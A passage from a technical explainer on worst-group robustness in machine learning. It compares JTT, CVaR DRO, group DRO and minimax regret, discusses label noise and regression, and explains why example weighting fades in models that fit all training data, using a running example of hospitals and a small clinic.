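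These results may help explain why JTT does better than distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk (CVaR DRO), an older method that also needs no group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. If a group makes up at least α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed this value, so reducing the value protects every such group. But the set of highest-loss examples changes as the model learns, and examples outside it have no weight, whereas JTT keeps its error set fixed and gives the remaining examples a weight of 1.

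On Waterbirds, the best α for CVaR DRO was 0.2. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of its highest-loss set during training, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At some points CVaR DRO upweighted only 20% of the group. The loss on these images probably fell once the model had fitted them, so other images took their place. On CelebA, the highest-loss set had a slightly larger proportion of blond men than JTT's error set, but the set was so small that it included only 13% of all blond men. Worst-group accuracy under CVaR DRO was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA.

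For clinic C, α would have to be 0.002, which means training on the 20 highest-loss patients at any moment. Those could easily all come from the hospitals.

### When JTT misses a small source

The marker example is the best case for JTT. A first model that relies on the marker gets all 20 of clinic C's patients wrong and everyone else right, so the error set is exactly those 20 patients. At λ = 100 the clinic has 17% of the total weight, and at λ = 499 it has half.

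The clinic gets much less weight if the first model also makes ordinary mistakes at the hospitals. If the earlier accuracies of 95% at hospital A, 90% at hospital B and 40% at clinic C apply to the training patients, the error set contains 450 patients from A, 98 from B and 12 from C. At λ = 100, A has 82% of the weight, B 16% and C 1.8%. Raising λ further cannot lift the clinic's share above 2.1%. Even if the first model got all 20 clinic patients wrong, the clinic could reach a third of the weight only if the model made fewer than 40 mistakes among the 9,980 hospital patients.

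JTT also does not raise the share of a source that is rare but no harder than the others. If the first model's error rate at the clinic equals its overall error rate, the clinic keeps its 0.2% share whatever λ is. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that methods without group labels helped little when an attribute was merely rare. The cut-off between right and wrong is also abrupt. With two possible diagnoses, a patient whose correct diagnosis gets a probability of 49% from the first model is given a weight of λ, while one at 51% is given a weight of 1, although their losses are close, at 0.71 and 0.67.

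Memorisation can leave the clinic worse off than under ERM. Suppose the first model has memorised all 20 clinic patients but still gets 50 hospital patients wrong. At λ = 100, the clinic's share of the training weight falls from 0.2% to 0.13%, even if the model would misdiagnose most of the clinic's new patients. Choosing T carefully can prevent this, but the results are sensitive to the choice. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods that infer groups from training errors reach a worst-group accuracy of 79% on Waterbirds with exact early stopping and 68% without it.

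One remedy is to make the first model worse at learning exceptions. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) give each training example its own adjustable term, which is added to the network's output. These terms can fit the hard examples during training, so the network itself learns less about them. They then remove the terms, collect the examples the network gets wrong, and continue training the same network with those examples upweighted.

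They also propose deciding when to stop without group labels, by choosing the point where accuracy differs least between classes. If all groups have similar accuracy, the classes must too, but similar accuracy across classes does not guarantee similar accuracy across groups. A model could be equally accurate on healthy and ill patients overall and still fail at clinic C, because the clinic has too few patients to change either figure much.

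Another remedy is to weight each example using a model that did not train on it. Qiu and colleagues train a full model on 80% of the data, then retrain only its last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example has a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the model gave to its correct label, with a further correction for class size. The weight falls smoothly as p rises. At γ = 4.4, an example with p near 0 counts about 81 times as much as one of the same class with p near 1. On Waterbirds, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight, which are much more equal shares than JTT's. At clinic C, however, only about four patients would be available for retraining the last layer.

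Pezeshki and colleagues instead train two models, each on a random half of the data. When one model confidently misclassifies an example from the other half, their method tends to replace that example's label with the mistaken prediction. This reinforces both models' reliance on misleading cues. After training, the researchers flag every example whose original label either model fails to predict. Each combination of label and flag then becomes a group for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1% with these inferred groups and 86.5% with human annotations.

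*ProME* (2026) avoids an empty error set by ranking examples instead of checking whether the model gets them right. It scores each example by its margin relative to class prototypes (typical representations of each class) and splits the training data at the median. The low-margin half is therefore never empty, but half of a large pool is a very broad target when the source at risk has 20 patients.

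### Label noise

When a model has learned the general pattern, its predictions differ from the labels of mislabelled examples, much as they do for exceptions to a spurious correlation. Upweighting the first model's mistakes can therefore upweight wrong labels. If 1% of the hospitals' labels were wrong in the marker example, about 100 hospital patients would join the clinic's 20 in the error set, and the clinic's share of the set would fall from 100% to 17%. If 10% of the labels were wrong, its share would fall to 2%.

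Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, flipped random labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
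| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds, JTT was already worse than ERM at 10% label noise. At 20%, its average accuracy was 13.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had largely learned to give the wrong answer. JTT's upweighting can explain this. Suppose 20 of every 100 landbirds are labelled "waterbird" and the first model disagrees with all 20 labels. At λ = 100, the wrong labels have a total weight of 2,000 and the 80 correct ones a total weight of 80. A final model too regularised to memorise individual images will then tend to classify landbirds as waterbirds. In this simplified calculation, wrong labels outweigh correct ones when λ exceeds (1 − η)/η, where η is the share of wrong labels. At λ = 100,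 that happens at about 1% noise. In the experiment the reversal came later, as average accuracy was still 67.0% at 10% noise.

Oh and colleagues' method, END, selects examples on which the first model is uncertain, whether or not its prediction matches the label. If the model is confident that a mislabelled landbird is a landbird, END does not select it. Oh and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that wrong labels are more common among examples with high loss than in the data as a whole, but not among highly uncertain examples. For this to work with a neural network, the first model must not memorise the wrong labels, so END trains it with a loss that is less sensitive to them.

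Label noise harms selection by errors even when the first model is robust to that noise. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a robust model still disagrees with the wrong labels, which puts the mislabelled examples in the error set. They tested two methods related to JTT that retrain only the last layer. On Waterbirds with 10% noise, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.2% to 79.3% for RAD, which upweights all the errors, and from 92.8% to 7.6% for SELF, which retrains on the errors with the highest loss. Group reweighting with correct group labels still reached 84.8% at 30% noise, so noisy labels are far more damaging when they also determine which examples get extra weight.

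Their remedy is to correct the labels before looking for errors, by giving each example the majority label of its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. At 30% noise, RAD reached 86.9% with this step and 19.5% without it. But the features came from a network trained on clean labels. The method reached 68.9% when Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) evaluated it with noise affecting the whole training process, in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

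Label noise confined to small groups is even harder to handle. When Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the two smaller Waterbirds groups, the neighbour method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% at 10% noise to 7.5% at 60% noise. Once more than half of a group's labels are wrong, a majority vote among its members tends to confirm the mistakes. A clinic that labels its X-rays badly could cause the same problem, even if few labels in the whole pool were wrong.

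Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, uses a small reference set instead of the model's errors. The set contains correctly labelled validation examples, mainly from the groups that need protection. Within each class, training examples whose features are closer to the reference set get more weight. POTER still reached 78.3% when 60% of the labels in the smaller groups were wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a carefully labelled set with group annotations, and reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy with up to 40% of the other labels corrupted. For clinic C, the trusted examples for either method would have to come from the same 20 patients.

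Ordinary annotation errors can also end up in the error set. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) looked for training examples whose features were unusually far from the average of their class. In FEVER, a dataset of factual claims paired with evidence, they found 24 annotation errors among 100 such outliers and 1 among 100 other examples. In MultiNLI, the counts were 10 and 4. Removing outliers from JTT's error set raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.5% to 77.3% but did not improve it on FEVER. It could also remove correctly labelled examples from a small source, which may be outliers simply because they are unlike the rest.

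Wrong labels also limit the argument that an error set can safely be too broad, because upweighting a mislabelled example gives its wrong label more influence on training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) selects examples by how sensitive a fully trained model is to perturbations of them. This method flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as the smaller groups contain, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper argues that recall matters more than precision because upweighting a majority example that the model already gets right does little harm. That is plausible when the extra examples have correct labels, though the evidence is a single run on one dataset.

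### Regression

JTT's definition of the error set does not work for regression, where the model predicts a number and almost every prediction is slightly wrong. One could instead select all examples with an error above a threshold, or a fixed number with the largest errors. Both choices favour sources whose outcomes vary widely or whose measurements are noisy. If errors are typically around 10 units at hospital A and 2 at clinic C, the selected examples will come almost entirely from A, even if 2 units is a serious error at the clinic and 10 is unavoidable at the hospital.

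Oh and colleagues tested the version that selects the largest errors on Davis, a dataset for predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins, with groups defined by drug and by protein. Mean squared error was higher than with ERM both in the worst group (1.196 compared with 0.860) and on average (0.299 compared with 0.268). They attribute the failure to noisy measurements among the selected examples. Selecting by uncertainty instead reduced the worst group's error to 0.785.

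## Group distributionally robust optimisation: minimising the worst source's loss

Group reweighting and JTT both minimise a weighted average, so low losses at the hospitals can make up for a high loss at clinic C. Group DRO rules this out by minimising the highest of the groups' average losses:

J(θ) = max_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

In the earlier example, a model with a loss of 0.35 at every source is better by group DRO's objective than one with losses of 0.10 at each hospital and 0.70 at clinic C. Like group reweighting, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the trained model does not use these labels to make predictions.

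Group DRO is named after a more general problem, distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst of a set of distributions that a model might face. In group DRO, the set contains every possible mixture of the groups. If future patients come from group g with probability q_g, the expected loss is Σ_g q_g L_g, a weighted average that cannot exceed the largest group loss. With losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 at the three sources, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.53, and only a population entirely of clinic C's patients has a loss of 1.0. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, unless several tie for the highest loss. A limit on the worst group's loss also holds for any mixture of the same groups, but it may not hold for a new hospital whose patients differ from all of them.

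### The online algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would take a pass through the whole training set at every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group and update the weights and the model together. The weights start out equal, and each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probabilities, and draw a random example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
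3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples and can update several groups at once. Suppose the three sources have equal weights and losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. The multipliers are e^0.1 = 1.105, e^0.2 = 1.221 and e^0.5 = 1.649. Dividing each multiplier by their sum, 3.975, gives new weights of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41.

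If the losses stayed constant, clinic C would have 94% of the weight after ten updates. Normally, the extra weight lowers the clinic's loss, and its share stops growing once the losses are equal. The ratio of two groups' weights is exp(η × the accumulated difference between their losses), so the weights reflect the whole course of training, whereas JTT sets its weights once.

The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges when the loss is convex, which means that averaging the parameters of two models never gives a loss above the average of their losses. After T steps, the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest possible value is at most:

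2m √[10(R²G² + B² ln m) / T]

Here m is the number of groups, and R, G and B are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The bound applies to the parameters averaged over all steps. Halving it takes four times as many steps. If the number of groups doubles, keeping the same bound also takes about four times as many steps.

Neural networks' losses are not convex in their parameters, so this guarantee does not cover them. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, prove convergence for a related algorithm without assuming convexity. The algorithm adds a penalty, with strength λ, for moving the group weights away from chosen starting weights, which keeps the weight from all going to one group. With equal starting weights and such a penalty applied to each group's average loss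 L_g, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_g/λ). For losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 13%, 20% and 67%. Training approaches group reweighting as λ grows very large and group DRO as λ nears zero.

Feoktistov and colleagues' objective uses each group's total loss, not its average. It multiplies each total by the number of groups and divides by the size of the whole dataset. An average loss of 1.0 at clinic C counts as 3 × 0.002 × 1.0 = 0.006, while an average of 0.2 at hospital A counts as 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.54, so the weight would move towards hospital A. The objective would have to use averages to protect a small source.

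### Small groups missing from minibatches

The algorithm above picks groups with equal probability. If a program instead draws batches from the pooled data, it will often have no estimate of a small group's loss. With batches of 128, the size that Sagawa and colleagues used for images, 77% of batches would contain no patient from clinic C.

If the program does not multiply the weight of an absent group, the clinic's weight in the example above would fall from 33% to 30% in a step without clinic patients, although its loss is five times hospital A's. Before normalisation, the logarithm of the clinic's weight would grow by an average of 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.23 = 0.11 per step, compared with 0.10 for hospital A and 0.20 for hospital B. Over many steps, the clinic would therefore lose weight to hospital B, whose loss is less than half as high.

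Drawing examples from every group at each step avoids this. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) do so for groups of patients who have had different medical tests. They also keep a running average of each group's loss, because a loss estimated from a few patients can jump from one batch to the next. If the running average is 1.0 and each new batch counts for a tenth, a batch loss of 3.0 raises the average only to 1.2.

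### Comparison with fixed weights

Group DRO changes its weights during training, but in convex problems a fixed weighting could give the same model. Suppose hospital A's loss is θ² and clinic C's is 4(θ − 1)², where θ is the model's only parameter. Group DRO chooses θ = 2/3, where both losses are 0.44. Fixed weights of 2/3 on the hospital and 1/3 on the clinic give the same θ, because the weighted slopes of the two losses cancel there. Group reweighting weights the two sources equally, so it gives the clinic more weight than group DRO does and chooses θ = 0.8, where the loss is 0.64 at the hospital and 0.16 at the clinic.

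Sagawa and colleagues prove the general result for continuous, convex losses and a convex, compact set of models (one that is bounded and includes its boundary). Under these conditions, the group DRO solution minimises the average loss over some mixture of the groups, though other models may minimise it too.

For non-convex losses, there may be no such mixture. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6 but every weighting gives a model with a worst loss of 1.0. Suppose one specialised model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, another has losses of 1 and 0, and a compromise has 0.6 on both. The compromise averages 0.6 under any weights, but the model that specialises in the more heavily weighted point averages 0.5 or less, so weighted training never selects the compromise.

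Convexity rules this out because averaging the parameters of the two specialised models would give a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, which is lower than the compromise's loss. Even when suitable weights exist, they depend on the group DRO solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the original problem, and inverse group size is only a guess at them.

### Adjusting for group size

Group DRO compares training losses, but small groups tend to have larger generalisation gaps, as on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

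J(θ) = max_g [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g]

The constant C is a hyperparameter. The square root comes from theoretical bounds in which the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The added term does not depend on the model, so in ERM or group reweighting it would only add a constant to the average loss and would not affect training. In group DRO, it affects which group has the highest value, and therefore how the group weights change.

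With C = 1, the adjustment is 0.01 for hospital A, 0.03 for hospital B and 0.22 for clinic C. The clinic's weight therefore keeps rising relative to hospital A's until the clinic's training loss is 0.21 lower than the hospital's.

With strong regularisation, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy hardly changed. Without enough regularisation, a large network can fit every training example, and group DRO then loses most of its advantage.

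On the Waterbirds validation set, C = 2 gave the best worst-group accuracy. At C = 4, the smaller groups improved but larger ones, such as landbirds on land, got worse. Even C = 2 could be too high for clinic C. The clinic's adjustment would be 0.45, so the objective could not fall below 0.45 even if the model fitted all 20 patients perfectly. Hospital A's adjustment would be 0.02, so reducing its loss below 0.43 would not lower the objective. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct diagnosis a probability of only 65%.

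### When the highest loss is mostly noise

Group DRO can also leave a small source with no influence on the model. Suppose a model predicts a measurement with a single number, θ. At a large source the measurements have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while at a small source they are always 1. The mean squared errors are θ² + 1 and (θ − 1)². The 1 in the large source's error is irreducible loss, which no choice of θ can remove. The larger of the two errors is therefore smallest at θ = 0, the value that training on the large source alone would give.

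| Training | θ | Loss at the large, noisy source | Loss at the small, clean source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 90/10 split | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Group DRO | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For any θ above 0, the large source has the higher loss, so the algorithm shifts weight towards it until θ reaches 0, which is the same result as training on the large source alone. The model then does worse on the small source than it would under ERM, even though an available model fits that source perfectly.

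How well group DRO protects the small source depends on the noise in the large source. If the large source's measurements have variance v ≤ 1, group DRO chooses θ = (1 − v)/2. At v = 0.5, the small source's loss is 0.56, lower than ERM's 0.81 but higher than the 0.25 under equal weights. Above v = 0.8, group DRO is worse for the small source than ERM.

A more flexible model could predict 0 at the large source and 1 at the small one, but group DRO would do little to favour that solution. The highest loss is at least 1 whatever the model predicts, so any loss up to 1 at the small source is equally good under the objective. The same can happen in classification. If a quarter of hospital A's labels were wrong at random, its loss could not fall below about 0.56. Reducing clinic C's loss below that level would then not improve the group DRO objective, even if the clinic's labels were all correct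 and easy to predict.

If the small source is the noisy one, group DRO gives it too much weight. With losses of θ² at the large source and (θ − 1)² + 1 at the small one, the solution is θ = 1. Compared with equal weights, this lowers the small source's loss from 1.25 to 1 and raises the large source's from 0.25 to 1.

### Minimising regret instead

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing groups by regret. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model under consideration could achieve on that group:

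J(θ) = max_g [L_g(θ) − L_g*], where L_g* = min_θ' L_g(θ')

In the example above, L_g* is 1 for the large source and 0 for the small one, so the regrets are θ² and (θ − 1)². The larger regret is smallest at θ = 0.5. Equal weights give the same solution here, and it does not depend on how noisy the large source is.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example with only two candidate estimates, 0.3 and 0.6. One group's outcome is always 0.1, while the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.04 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, while 0.6 has errors of 0.25 and 0.26. Group DRO selects 0.6 because its larger error, 0.26, is below 0.29. But 0.6 has a regret (excess error over the better estimate for that group) of 0.21 in the predictable group, whereas 0.3 has a regret of only 0.03 in the noisy group.

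Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, explain why the problem does not arise in ordinary training. Squared error is the sum of the squared distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for that input, and the variance of the outcome around that average. On a single distribution, the variance is the same for every model, so it does not affect which one is best. When groups have different variances, however, the variance affects which group has the highest loss. Minimising the highest regret removes this effect and, if the model class includes the true averages, minimises the largest distance from them in any group.

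*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) similarly concludes that, for regression with unlimited data, changing the noise levels does not change the solution with the lowest maximum regret. Minimising the maximum regret can even work better than minimising the maximum error when the solutions are judged by raw error. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) tests this by compressing data from several sources into fewer dimensions. When the sources had different amounts of noise, minimising the highest regret gave roughly the same solution as on noiseless data. Minimising the highest reconstruction error gave a solution with a higher worst reconstruction error than the regret solution had.

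Regret is not always the better choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case with two groups and three models, shown here with the small difference between two of the losses set to 0.01:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimising the highest regret selects f₂, whose loss is 0.01 lower than f₃'s on group 1 but more than twice as high on group 2. Group DRO selects f₃, arguably the better model. The regret criterion selects f₂ because f₁ achieves a loss of 0 on group 1, which raises the other models' regret there, even though f₁ does badly on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang note that such differences between the groups' best models may result from overfitting.

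### Estimating the best achievable loss

Calculating regret requires an estimate of L_g* for every group. Agarwal and Zhang train a separate model on each group and use its training loss. This adds a training run for every group, and the estimate can be far too low for a small source. A flexible model could fit clinic C's 20 patients perfectly, giving an estimate of 0 however noisy their labels are. The clinic's regret would then equal its raw loss, and it would get too much weight because of label noise, as in group DRO.

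Measuring the loss on held-out patients avoids this error but can cause the opposite one. A model trained on very few patients may do badly on new ones, which makes the clinic's best achievable loss look too high and its regret too low. In the example with a noisy large source, overestimating the small source's best loss by 0.5 would move θ from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise its actual loss from 0.25 to 0.56. Konti and colleagues point out that only differences between the groups' errors matter, because an error shared by all groups cancels out.

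They estimate the best loss for each group with nested cross-validation. They set aside one part of the data, train a model on the rest, and measure its loss on the part set aside. They choose the type of model by a further round of cross-validation within the training data, so that no patient's data is used both to select a model and to evaluate it. After repeating this for every part, they average the losses and lower the average by half the width of its confidence interval, because an estimate that is too high would hide a group's need for improvement.

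For a small hospital, this safety margin can remove most of the correction. One of Konti and colleagues' datasets contains 920 heart patients from four hospitals, 123 of them in Switzerland. The margin lowered the Swiss estimate from 0.237 to 0.027. When each hospital used a different set of features, the method's worst regret was 0.219, compared with 0.178 for a baseline with inverse-frequency weights. They suggest that unreliable estimates are a likely reason, along with another part of their method that aligns patients across hospitals. The comparison is also uncertain because it measures regret against the same estimates.

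Their method had a lower worst regret than a method based on the raw worst-group loss (0.278 compared with 0.299) on a health survey of 17,005 adults, divided into three groups with different features. However, the two methods also had different architectures.

Hastings and colleagues avoid estimating L_g* altogether. For each group, they train a second model, f, to find errors that the main model, h, could correct. They then minimise the largest value, over groups and over f, of:

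average of 2(y − h(x))f(x) − f(x)²

If h is too low by 0.5 on average for some kind of input, f can predict 0.5 there and obtain a value of 0.25. f cannot predict noise that averages to zero. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible f, the largest value f can obtain for a group equals that group's regret in squared error. In the paper's experiments, this method took less time than training a separate reference model for each group and performed about as well.

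With 20 patients, however, a very flexible f could memorise each error, including the noise. If f(x) equals y − h(x), the value is (y − h(x))², the raw squared error, and the method reduces to group DRO. Regularisation has to limit f to prevent this.

Agarwal and Zhang also propose a scaled version that accounts for uncertainty. It divides each group's regret by a number that grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. With their formula for bounded losses, these numbers are about 1.1 for hospital A and 27 for clinic C, so a regret of 0.26 at the clinic counts the same as 0.01 at the hospital. This keeps the clinic's uncertainty from weakening the guarantees for the hospitals, but it gives small groups less priority, whereas the C/√n_g adjustment gives them more. The scaling works best when one model is optimal for every source, because then no trade-off is needed. If the clinic needs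 a different model, the scaling tends to sacrifice the clinic's performance.

### Groups left out of the objective

Both group DRO and its regret version protect only the groups that researchers list. Suppose the losses at hospital A, hospital B and clinic C are θ², (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². With the usual shares of the data, ERM gives θ = 0.096 and a clinic loss of 1.20. Group DRO over only the two hospitals gives θ = 0.5, which raises the clinic's loss to 2.25. If the clinic is also listed, group DRO gives θ = 0 and the clinic's loss falls to 1.

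*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proves that any division into two or more groups has at least one group whose omission carries a risk of this kind. When group DRO omits that group, either the ERM model is already a solution or some solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. The proof starts from the fact that ERM minimises the average loss, so any model with different group losses must be worse than ERM on at least one group. The result does not mean that every omission causes harm, or that training will find the harmful solution.

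In the paper's experiments, group DRO often helped even when the groups supplied were incomplete. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, the researchers supplied either race or gender and measured accuracy on combinations of the two. Worst-group accuracy was about 70% with group DRO and 41.7% with ERM. However, a method that only retrained the classifier with balanced classes reached about 71% without group labels in training, so much of group DRO's improvement may come from balancing the diagnoses.

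The evidence from CivilComments is weaker. With one identity known at a time, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ERM. But ERM scored 63.2% in another comparison in the same paper, and against that figure group DRO would show a clear gain for only one of the three identities tested.

### Groups that mix different cases

Group DRO cannot target a poorly predicted subgroup within a listed group. It changes the weight of whole groups, so it cannot emphasise clinic C's 5 patients with pneumonia without also emphasising its 15 healthy ones.

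Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) show how serious this can be in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, where they divided CelebA into two groups designed to conflict. One contained all 1,387 blond men, together with 1,387 dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women. Giving this group more weight helps to break the link between men and dark hair, but it strengthens a link between women and dark hair. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.1% with the usual four groups but only 42.9% with the two mixed groups, close to ERM's 40.1%.

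They also tested a more natural division on a collection of tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 56.0% when the groups were combinations of dialect and label, but 35.2% when they were defined by dialect alone, compared with 34.3% for ERM. Dialect groups resemble data sources in that each contains examples with every label, so this result suggests that grouping by source alone is sometimes not enough.

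Zhou and colleagues address this by also upweighting the highest-loss examples within each group, selecting a smaller fraction of the examples in larger groups. This raised worst-group accuracy with the imperfect groups to 82.9% on CelebA and 48.4% on the tweets. But selecting examples by loss can also upweight mislabelled examples, as in JTT.

### Overlapping groups

Dividing the data more finely separates such cases, but it also makes the groups smaller. Researchers who care about source, diagnosis and sex can instead group patients by each attribute separately, so that every patient belongs to three groups. The group DRO objective still works, because each group has an average loss. An example's total weight is the sum of q_g/n_g over the groups it belongs to. However, the version of the algorithm described above assigns each example to only one group.

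Alternatively, they can form a separate group for each combination. The loss of any larger group is a weighted average of the losses of the combinations within it, so limiting the highest combination loss also protects every source, diagnosis and sex. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. In CivilComments, eight identities, each mentioned or not, and two labels make 512 combinations. At clinic C, dividing 20 patients by diagnosis, sex and two age bands would leave an average of 2.5 in each group.

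Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA with the data divided into many small groups. They replaced the attribute "male" with the related attribute "wearing lipstick" and added four others, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it trained on those groups directly and 37.8% for ERM. The many unnecessary groups therefore lowered accuracy only moderately, but CelebA is a large dataset, and the loss might be greater on a smaller one.

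## Why weights stop mattering when a model fits every training example

Group reweighting, JTT and group DRO all change how much each training example counts. In a neural network large enough to fit every example, this can end up making almost no difference to the trained model. The argument has four steps:

1. The model can bring its loss on every training example down to zero.
2. Every example has a positive weight.
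3. A weighted average of the losses is then zero only if every loss is zero, and the same goes for the largest group loss. ERM, group reweighting, the second stage of JTT and group DRO therefore all have the same best models.
4. Many different models fit all the training examples, but gradient descent tends to reach the same one whatever the weights.

The fourth step is needed because models that fit the training set equally well can differ on new patients. One might use the marker on the X-rays and another the appearance of the lungs. Each objective has the same value for these models. Group DRO's adjustment for group size doesn't change this, because it adds the same constants to the group losses of each model.

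### Why training reaches the same model

In a linear model of the marker example, a positive score means pneumonia and a negative score means a healthy patient. One input records the marker and another the appearance of the lungs, each as +1 or −1. The marker matches the diagnosis at both hospitals and contradicts it at clinic C, while the lungs match the diagnosis for 90% of patients at every source. Each film also has its own input, such as a scratch found on no other film. These 10,000 extra inputs let the model fit every training patient but don't help it diagnose new ones.

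Training starts with all coefficients at zero and minimises the squared difference between each score and a target of +1 or −1. Each gradient step adds a multiple of every patient's inputs to the coefficients, so the final coefficients are a combination of 10,000 input vectors. Only one such combination gives every patient their target score, so training reaches the same coefficients whatever the weights, which affect only how quickly it does so. The final coefficients are 0.98 for the marker and 0.02 for the lungs, so the model misdiagnoses every new patient at clinic C, even if each of the clinic's training patients counts 450 times as much as one from hospital A.

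Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for a broad class of methods they call generalised reweighting. At each step, such a method assigns weights that add up to 1 to the training examples, then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights can be fixed, as in group reweighting, or change during training, as in group DRO. For linear models with squared loss, the proof assumes that the input vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. If the training loss approaches zero, the final model depends only on the starting point and the training examples, not on the weights. The loss approaches zero if the steps are small enough and every weight settles at a positive value.

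An experiment on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, illustrates the result. ERM, group reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model.

For neural networks, the theorem requires very wide, fully connected layers, smooth activation functions (which excludes the common ReLU) and a particular way of setting the initial parameters. The parameters of such a network move so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model. When weighted and unweighted networks start from the same parameters and train for a long time, the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero as the width grows. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for such networks may not carry over to ordinary ones, and that the theorem assumes training without early stopping.

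Classifiers usually minimise the log loss, which approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. If z is an example's score in favour of its correct label, the loss is about e^(−z) once z is large. With a weight of w, it becomes:

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 450 is therefore equivalent to subtracting ln 450, or 6.1, from the score. That is a big change when scores are around 5 but negligible when they are in the thousands.

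As the coefficients of a linear classifier grow, their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap to the nearest training example. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why whole-number weights do not affect the maximum-margin classifier. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not change which examples are nearest. They credit the proof for general fixed weights to Xu and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues extend it to weights that change during training. The extension covers only linear models, because the linear approximation to a wide network stops being accurate when the network's parameters grow without limit.

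Training can take an enormous number of steps to get close to this limit. With a fixed step size, a linear classifier's scores grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching a score of 61, ten times the shift of 6.1, would take something like 10²⁶ steps. But in experiments with neural networks, weights lose much of their effect within an ordinary training run, so the maximum-margin result is at best part of the explanation.

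### The experiments that exposed the problem

Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that group DRO can fail in this way. They trained networks with standard settings until these fitted nearly all the training data, then repeated the training with a much stronger penalty on large weights or for only a few epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

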